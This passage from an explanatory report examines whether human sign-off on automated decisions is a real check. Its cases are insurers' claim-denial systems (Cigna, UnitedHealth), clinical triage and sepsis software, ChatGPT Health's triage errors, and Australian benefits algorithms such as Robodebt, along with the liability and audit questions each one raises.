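Insurers also have physicians sign refusals, partly because laws in some places require a physician's review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patients' files. Its investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told the reporters. A system called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and doctors approved the resulting refusals in batches.

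According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 12 doctors.

Cigna replied that PxDx matches billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helps the company pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. A patient can still be left with the bill. The reply has some force, because if the only question is whether a code appears on a list, a doctor adds little by checking it again. But in that case the software has decided the claim, and the doctor's signature certifies a medical judgement that nobody made. A doctor who opened the file might have found a good reason for the test that the code didn't capture.

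The doctors ProPublica described had the formal power to reject a denial, but the batch process gave them neither the evidence nor the time to do so. Automation bias does not explain this, because it involves giving the software's result too much weight, and these doctors never considered the result at all.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their complaint alleges that Cigna issued refusals at a rate of about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, wrote that the company was still fighting the case in September 2026.

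### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns care after a hospital stay. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built an algorithm, nH Predict, that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of a physician's judgement.

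UnitedHealth denies this and says the lawsuit has no merit. It says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and care providers to plan. The company says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The claims that circulate about the case have very different standing.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
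| UnitedHealth let nH Predict override doctors | The patients' complaint | Allegation, which UnitedHealth denies |
| Patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% appealed | The patients' complaint | Allegation |
| naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline | Internal documents obtained by the news outlet STAT | Press report |
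| Patients may sue for breach of contract | Ruling of February 2025 | Decided, without deciding the facts |
| UnitedHealth must hand over internal records about the algorithm | Ruling of March 2026 | Decided, without deciding the facts |

The February 2025 ruling, which Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, let some claims proceed but did not confirm any of the allegations. At such an early stage, a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations were true. The judge also dismissed several claims under state law. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own coverage documents. Even a win for the patients might show that UnitedHealth failed to provide the review it had promised without showing how often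 nH Predict was wrong.

Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the March 2026 order covers documents on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for human claims review, which UnitedHealth replaced with nH Predict. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected that it was too late.

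The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and requires the parties to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

The reported 1% target matters for sign-off whatever the court decides. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, staff could rarely depart from the prediction without missing the target. If it applied to an average, they could give one patient longer only by giving another less. Either way, staff would have kept the power to disagree with the prediction, but their employer would have penalised them for using it.

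### Why appeals do not measure the error rate

The 90% figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, though many people have read it as nH Predict's error rate. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, patients appeal 0.2% of the refusals, and 90% of the appeals succeed. Then 180 appeals succeed and 20 fail. If the appeals were all decided correctly, 180 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were right. Any number of the other 99,800 refusals could also be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

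The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. They may have the strongest cases, or a doctor willing to write on their behalf, in which case the reversal rate overstates how often refusals are wrong. Some of the worst errors may go unchallenged because the patient was too ill to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the patient sent new evidence, and the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence the insurer had.

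More appeals narrow the range only a little. Potter reports that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, at least 9.6% of the refusals, or more than 300,000, were wrong, but the upper limit is still above 90%.

An insurer or regulator could find the real rate of mistaken refusals by drawing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and having independent physicians review the files without knowing the original decision. A few hundred files would give a useful estimate. The high reversal rate on appeal is a good reason to demand this audit.

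### Liability for disagreeing with the software

People who sign off on decisions at an insurance company may risk discipline for departing from the software, while in a hospital part of the risk comes from the courts. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-jury experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. The main study was published in NEJM AI in June 2025.

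More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed on a scan and the other for missing a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the case mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI makes mistakes. The table combines figures for the brain bleed from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

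| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so differences between versions come from the AI's result and what participants knew about it. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right unless they know its error rate.

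These findings give a radiologist a selfish reason to defer. If the AI marks something and she wrongly dismisses it, she is in a worse legal position than if the hospital had no AI. If the AI marks nothing and she also misses the abnormality, her position is no worse and may be slightly better. The law would reinforce both kinds of automation bias by making it riskier to dismiss a false mark and a little safer to look quickly at an unmarked scan. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

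In a later experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. When the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the result and again afterwards, 53% thought so.

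The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times, so participants gave credit for the procedure. A careful first reading might well catch errors, but a hospital could get much of the legal benefit from a hasty one. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Mock jurors who read a short summary alone may judge differently from a real jury that hears experts and deliberates.

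### The moral crumple zone

Some signers are in a position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and control passed suddenly to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Public accounts then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

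AI scribes fit this description fairly well. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of a note, while the vendor controls the design and updates. If an update makes the scribe more likely to invent examination findings, the doctor may learn of the change only by catching an invented finding. Alerts may work in a similar way. A vendor risks blame for an injury if it leaves out a warning, but if it adds a useless one, the burden falls on the doctor, whose dismissal of the warning stays on record.

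Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim quotes, argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than vendors, hospitals or regulators.

But not every signer who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. The radiologist in the mock trials had the scan, the training and the authority to decide, and holding such a person responsible is not obviously unfair. Accountability can also make people more careful, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that automation bias varies with it. Blame is useful only if the signer could have checked properly, however, and a higher penalty for missed errors will not help a doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim catch more of them.

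In November 2026, the American Medical Association proposed laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Moving liability to vendors would give them more reason to fix faults that only they can fix. But a complete shield would also remove one of doctors' reasons to read an AI's output before signing off on it. A narrower rule could protect doctors who can show that they properly checked the output, though courts would need a way to tell whether they had.

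### Signs of a real check

Time per case is the easiest sign to collect, because most systems already record when a user opens a file and when she approves the result. It works best as a minimum, since nobody can read a claim file in 1.2 seconds and an approval at that speed is good evidence that no check took place. A longer time is weaker evidence that one did, because the signer may have left the file open while answering the telephone. Variation may be more informative than the average. A reviewer who reads the files should spend longer on complicated ones, so one who takes eight seconds on every file is probably not reading them.

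The rate of changes is harder to interpret, because the right rate depends on how often the software is wrong. If an audit shows that 5% of refusals are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, she should reverse about 2.5% of the refusals she sees. Her chance of reversing none of 200 refusals would be 0.975^200, or about 0.6%, so a run like that would justify a closer look at her work. A high rate of changes is less reassuring than it seems, as the message simulation showed, so auditors should count corrected errors and leave out changes of wording.

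Planted test cases measure most directly whether reviewers catch errors. A hospital could slip a draft message with a known error into a doctor's queue, record whether she corrects it, and block the message before it reaches a patient. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Regular tests would also expose reviewers to errors more often, which might help them stay alert. The hospital would need to include drafts known to be sound, because a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

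Such tests need a fairly large number of planted errors. If a doctor catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly lie between 39% and 78%, so a hospital would learn more by pooling the results of a whole department than by ranking individuals. The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, including omissions. Fox and colleagues have published all 618 of their verified findings with the supporting evidence, and a hospital that uses an AI scribe could take its test cases from there.

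## Triage in emergency departments and by telephone or chatbot

Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom staff see first and where. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this in only a few minutes, using the patient's account and vital signs. There is less time to check a triage decision than a claim file, because a patient with a torn aorta cannot wait. Some hospitals now show the nurse a ranking from software, and chatbots offer similar advice to people at home.

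### Urgency scales and the errors they allow

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and level 2 is for others at high risk. Nurses divide the rest by how many kinds of test or treatment they expect each patient to need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

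Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both in 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%, and they recognised only 66% of the critically ill. The researchers worked out the right level from what happened later, so a feverish patient placed at level 3 counts as over-triaged if they turned out to need only one blood test, even though the nurse could not have known that.

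When the evidence is unclear, reducing missed emergencies tends to increase the number of patients rushed unnecessarily, and vice versa. Suppose software scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have emergencies, and staff treat the 100 with the highest scores as urgent. Those 100 include 40 of the emergencies and miss ten. If staff lower the cutoff to include 200 patients, they catch five more emergencies but also rush 95 more people who could have waited.

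People also trade under-triage against over-triage. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a study of out-of-hours calls, nurses under-triaged 3.7% of calls to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners, but were about twice as likely to over-triage. Reducing both errors at once requires better information or better judgement, which triage software is supposed to provide.

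### How software proposes a level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has been in live use at three American emergency departments. The software takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing conditions and means of arrival. From these it calculates three probabilities: that the patient will need intensive care or die in hospital, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will need admission. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the software recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

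The nurse receives the recommended triage level within seconds, with reasons in plain language. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), she then records whether she agrees and enters her own level. No level takes effect until she does, so she can weigh the recommendation as advice without having to override a result. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes a system in nine Shanghai emergency departments that also recommends a level from vital signs and the patient's complaint.

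The table compares the American departments in the 180 days before and after they introduced the tool. The figures for levels 1 and 2 come from subtraction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Patients at levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area where they don't need a bed, so moving people out of the crowded middle level freed up room. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. However, the study had no comparison departments without the tool, and departments introduced it between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was also affecting hospitals. Danaher, a medical technology company, employs at least one of the authors.

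Nurses with the tool identified more of the patients who later needed intensive care or died in hospital, so ranking many more patients as able to wait apparently did not hide more emergencies. The original study, by Andrew Taylor and colleagues, did not establish whether patients fared better after they left the department.

Nurses who often agreed with the software generally ranked patients better than the software did alone, and nurses who rarely agreed ranked them worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may simply have been better nurses, who knew when the software was right. The result therefore doesn't justify telling nurses to agree more. If told to do so, the first group might stop making the corrections that made their rankings better than the software's.

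There is little evidence from live use, and Hong, Crowder and colleagues write in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* that the effect of these tools on clinical outcomes is poorly defined. Studies that compare only triage rankings are easier to run, but their results vary greatly with the model. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' ranking of children in 76.1% of cases, while nurses matched it in 53.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%.

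### Accurate tools that doctors leave unopened

Decision-support software cannot catch a doctor's mistake if the doctor does not open the software. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial, reported by researchers in October 2026, of SHAKED in a busy emergency department. SHAKED is built on several LLMs and was designed for doctors treating patients rather than for triage. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

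Over the four weeks, doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with every extra hour on duty (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for two in three patients at the start of a shift (odds of 2 to 1) would open it for about 35% of patients after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil attributes the drop in use late in shifts to fatigue. It could also occur if the department was busier then, or if doctors spent those hours finishing cases they had already settled. Doctors also used the tool selectively, with odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations. Whatever the reason for the drop, a hospital that relies on such software as a second check would mostly lose that check late in the shift, when a tired doctor may need it most.

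Advice can also arrive too late to affect decisions. In the MARS-ED trial, which ReachMD describes, internal medicine specialists in a Maastricht emergency department saw a fairly accurate risk score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. They changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients. Forming a judgement first may protect doctors from bad advice, but here it meant that good information had almost no effect. The score may also have been hard to use, because it gave the patient's risk but no recommended action.

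### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis alerts help with triage by directing staff to the patient they should look at next. Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a 2021 test by outside researchers. Among admitted patients, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at its standard setting, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would miss 67 and raise about 242 false alarms.

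Researchers usually score sepsis models by the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic's model scored from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise the alarm after a doctor had already begun treatment.

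In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the first version in all four. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would need to check about 4 to 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 for the first version.

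Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. The cutoff that caught 60% of patients with sepsis was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's cutoff. At these cutoffs, even the better model gives no warning for the other 40%, and a nurse who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance could easily make an omission error.

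### Chatbots that advise patients directly

When someone at home asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, no clinician reviews the advice before the person acts on it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives such advice to the public, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of the tool. Researchers wrote 60 cases and ran each under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race, whether the patient lacked insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was.

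AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. Both errors together suggest that the tool rated too many cases as moderately urgent, since a badly placed cutoff would mostly produce one or the other. If so, making the tool more cautious would catch more emergencies but worsen the over-triage.

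The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes. In one asthma case, however, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A nurse reading the explanation might have noticed the contradiction, but a patient hoping to stay at home may read only the advice. The tool's prompts to contact a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

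The 960 responses came from only 60 distinct cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%. The researchers also tested the tool at one point in time, and developers update such models often. Other LLMs err towards caution. INFORMS (2026) describes one that under-triaged only two of 100 cases, although it chose the exact ESI level in 56% of them, about as often as people do.

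Few studies have tested triage tools with real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of patients using these tools in ordinary primary care and found four, all of tools that followed written rules. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies defined the errors differently. In one from Finland, only 53.7% of the advice matched the nurse's urgency level exactly, but 97.6% counted as safe because the researchers accepted smaller underestimates. In a Dutch study, an app under-triaged 11% of patients compared with a telephone nurse. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji regards real-world triage as the decisive test for chatbots and thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

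### A nurse who has already seen the ranking

In an emergency department, the nurse is supposed to catch what the software misses. In a hypothetical example, software ranks 200 of 1,000 patients as urgent, including 45 of the 50 emergencies. The other five are among the 800 patients it ranks low. A nurse who judges those 800 for herself finds three of the five, but if she is reassured by the low ranking and looks less closely, she finds only one, and the department misses four emergencies instead of two.

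Both nurses miss fewer emergencies than the software alone, which would miss five. But the reassurance removes two-thirds of the benefit of having a nurse check. In a department with 50,000 visits a year, that loss would mean 100 more missed emergencies annually. Staff might not notice, because only one in 160 of the low-ranked patients is an emergency. A nurse who assesses 40 of these patients in a shift would see one emergency about every four shifts, and she would usually be right to trust the ranking.

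Independent judgement also produces false alarms. If the first nurse moves 40 of the 800 patients up to catch her three, the other 37 could have waited. A nurse's judgement also doesn't always add information that the software lacks. In a study of hospital admissions summarised by epocrates, combining nurses' predictions with the software's did no better than using the software alone. But predicting admission is a different task from spotting a rare emergency, and an average over all patients could hide a few valuable corrections.

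### Software that can raise urgency but not lower it

One proposal would let software move patients up the queue by itself but allow only a person to move them down. Its rationale is that under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage may only mean extra tests. The rule would also limit some of the harm from prejudice in the software's rankings. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave AI models pairs of real patients and asked which patient to prioritise. The patients in each pair looked equally sick on arrival, but only one later got worse. Changing only a stigmatising label in the record moved some of the high-risk patients down. Under the proposed rule, such a label could not lead the software to lower a level that a nurse had already set.

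It matters, though, whether the nurse or the software ranks the patient first. If the software suggests level 4 and the nurse clicks to agree, a person has formally made the decision, but the department in the example still misses four emergencies. If the nurse records her own level first and the software can only make it more urgent, the department misses an emergency only when both the nurse and the software miss it, which happens twice in the example.

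But the urgent group grows from 200 patients to 240, and 192 of them could have waited. A person may move them down, but spending two minutes on each of the 200 patients the software ranked as urgent would take nearly seven hours. If nobody has that time, the real emergencies wait behind patients who are not urgent. If one doctor spends ten minutes on each patient, someone having a heart attack waits 20 minutes behind two people and 40 minutes behind four. Over-triage can therefore harm the patients the rule is meant to protect, and Sax and colleagues note that long waits are associated with higher mortality.

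A cautious tool could make the urgent group much larger. In *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, an app advised 213 of 378 people in an emergency waiting room to seek emergency treatment, while nurses ranked 75 as urgent. If the app could have raised patients' urgency on its own, the urgent group would have been at least 2.8 times as large. The app also ranked 34 patients lower than the nurses did. This is a rough estimate of how much the urgent group would grow, because the app's makers designed it to advise people on where to seek care, not to order a queue.

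The American triage tool saved time largely by helping nurses move patients from level 3 to the less urgent levels 4 and 5. The one-way rule would permit this because a nurse chose every level. But the rule would then depend on nurses to question reassuring recommendations, the kind for which automation bias is reportedly strongest.

Under a rule that lets software raise triage levels but never lower them, patients can still move down the queue. When the software raises ten patients' levels, the eleventh waits longer even though nobody has lowered hers. If the software failed to raise her level because of a label in her record, the rule does not protect her.

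The software could instead flag a patient for a prompt second look without changing their place in the queue. A nurse would then decide whether to move the patient up, and the hospital could set the cutoff so that staff had time to check every flagged patient. Some emergencies would wait a few minutes longer than if the software had acted alone, but fewer patients flagged by mistake would be moved ahead of them.

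A consumer chatbot has no nurse to lower the urgency it assigns. Under a strict rule that software may raise urgency but never lower it, the chatbot could send people to hospital but never tell them to stay at home, so everyone who consulted it about a cold would end up in a clinic or on the telephone to a nurse. A developer could instead let it reassure people about a short list of minor complaints and pass every other case to a telephone nurse, if the health service had enough nurses to answer.

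## Investigations of benefits systems that limited human discretion

A triage nurse who disagrees with the software can usually still move the patient. Staff in several benefits systems could not make that kind of correction, because the process had no step for it or because they lacked the legal authority. Official investigators have examined some of these systems, and the main failure they describe is that staff judgment had no effect on the outcome, not that staff gave the software's result too much weight, as in automation bias.

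Most of the cases depended on individual need or on hardship assessment, which means judging whether applying a rule would harm a particular person enough to justify an exception.

### Robodebt and averaged income

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often held only an annual total. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

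In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. She correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights without work and receives the full benefit. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the calculation produces a debt of A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

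Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually investigated such a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme removed most of this work and left people to explain the difference themselves, often several years later. If they did not reply or no longer had their payslips, the scheme based the debt on the averaged figure. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

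The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme concluded in its July 2023 report that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did", a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The useful human check was obtaining the payslips. An officer who approved averaged debts by the hundred would have been in much the same position as the Cigna doctors who refused claims in batches.

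Two of the Commission's recommendations dealt with automated decisions in general. One, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), would let people challenge an automated decision and get a clear account of it, and would make the rules and algorithms behind it public. The other would have an oversight body monitor and audit such systems. Neither would put a person in charge of each decision. They would make it easier to discover a bad rule such as averaging, which an outside expert could have spotted within minutes of reading the formula. They would do less for someone whom a generally sensible rule treats badly.

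### A discretion that the software left out

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to meet other requirements. Failures without a valid reason earn demerit points. Someone with five points enters a penalty zone if officials consider them capable of meeting the requirements. In that zone, the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third ends the payment. The person then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

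Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at that point unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer had to consider whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was still the right response in the circumstances. The government gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

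The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that nobody had changed the software to match. An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided whether there was a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment immediately, and no officer considered the second question. This happened to 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the pause, under a related provision.

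A diagram of this process would have shown a human decision before every cancellation, and the officers may have judged the excuses well. But the software also treated their judgment of the excuse as the decision on whether to cancel. Training them to be more sceptical of automated advice would not have helped, because the system gave them no advice about whether to cancel.

The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, but an officer who considered the circumstances of all 964 people would presumably still have cancelled some of their payments. Nobody knows how many, because those circumstances were not considered at the time. The loss was serious for those who should have kept their payments. The Ombudsman notes that a person on the payment is already below the poverty line, and describes the effect of losing it as potentially catastrophic.

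Considering each person's circumstances would have taken little staff time. There were about 36 cancellations a month. If an officer had spent half an hour on each, the work would have taken 18 hours a month, or less than three working days for one person.

According to DEWR, the failure occurred because its policy team assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment would do. DEWR also believed that the new wording only described existing practice, so it did not change its procedures or software. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error.

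The same 2022 law required DEWR's head to issue digital protections for job seekers, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, DEWR had drafted them but not issued them. It had put them off after the Robodebt report to keep them consistent with planned rules for the whole government. The Ombudsman thought it would have been much better to issue them and revise them later.

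DEWR's secretary accepted all the recommendations, including one not to resume the cancellations until the process complied with the law (DEWR, *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*). The Ombudsman published a second report on the cancellations in December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations addressed to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025).

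### Automating the discretion itself

The agencies could have fixed the software by adding a step where an officer decides whether to cancel or, in principle, by programming the software to make that decision. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion, because the courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise it.

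Parliament can pass a law that lets the government automate discretionary decisions, as a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) would do. The NDIS pays for support for Australians with disabilities. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported on 17 August that the Senate would probably pass the bill that week with the support of the opposition Coalition. The bill largely kept cuts from the May budget that the government expected to save A$37.8 billion over four years. Critics argued that the cuts would cause harm and that the states might not have alternative services ready in time.

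Even if the law allowed a discretion to be automated, a practical obstacle would remain. A program could easily spare the job seeker who turned up late, because the office can record an arrival time. It could not spare a woman who would have to move back in with a violent partner if she lost her payment, unless somebody had asked her about it and the form had a place for the answer. Discretion exists partly to deal with exceptions that a program's designers did not foresee.

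### How the aged-care tool sets a budget

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much continuing home care an older person in Australia can receive under a government programme called Support at Home. The system is in dispute, and its users knew from the start that they could not depart from its results.

An assessor interviews the person, for up to three hours in a complex case, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns a funding class and another sets the person's priority. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program classifications and budgets* (2026) lists eight classes for continuing care, each with a quarterly budget. The department maintains that the tool does not use AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The tool does use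 fixed rules and formulas, and the argument about discretion applies whether or not it is called AI.

Internal papers released under freedom-of-information law by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describe how the algorithm turns the answers into a class. It starts with what the person can do, such as washing or cooking. It then accounts for how well their needs are already being met, for instance by a spouse. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make someone's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support.

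The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but omit the third, a set of regression equations that give each factor a weight estimated from earlier data. In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. That was true in principle, but the experts would have needed the equations.

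Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, which the algorithm does not use. Officials told a Senate inquiry that these notes help the assessor write the person's support plan, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. For example, an assessor might note that a woman's husband, who helps her wash every day, is about to start chemotherapy. The note may affect which services the plan recommends, but it cannot affect the budget for them unless a scored question captures the same fact.

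### What the 22,002 assessments tested

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The reviewers considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. They did not examine the resulting model. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to judge whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They advised that such a system should first run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding.

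Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of two incontinence scales and a depression scale, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Very few took the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

The department later used the trial to support a broader claim than this. In its launch briefing, it anticipated that assessors would ask how anyone could know that the algorithm would reach the correct result without their clinical judgement. The suggested answer began with the 22,000 assessments. But those assessments informed the algorithm's design, and a large sample of answers does not show that the classes calculated from them are right.

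This also explains why opponents complain that the government introduced the algorithm without a trial, while the department points to 22,000 live trials. The department tried out the questions on a large scale but did not test the finished algorithm as the sole means of deciding people's funding. The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm.

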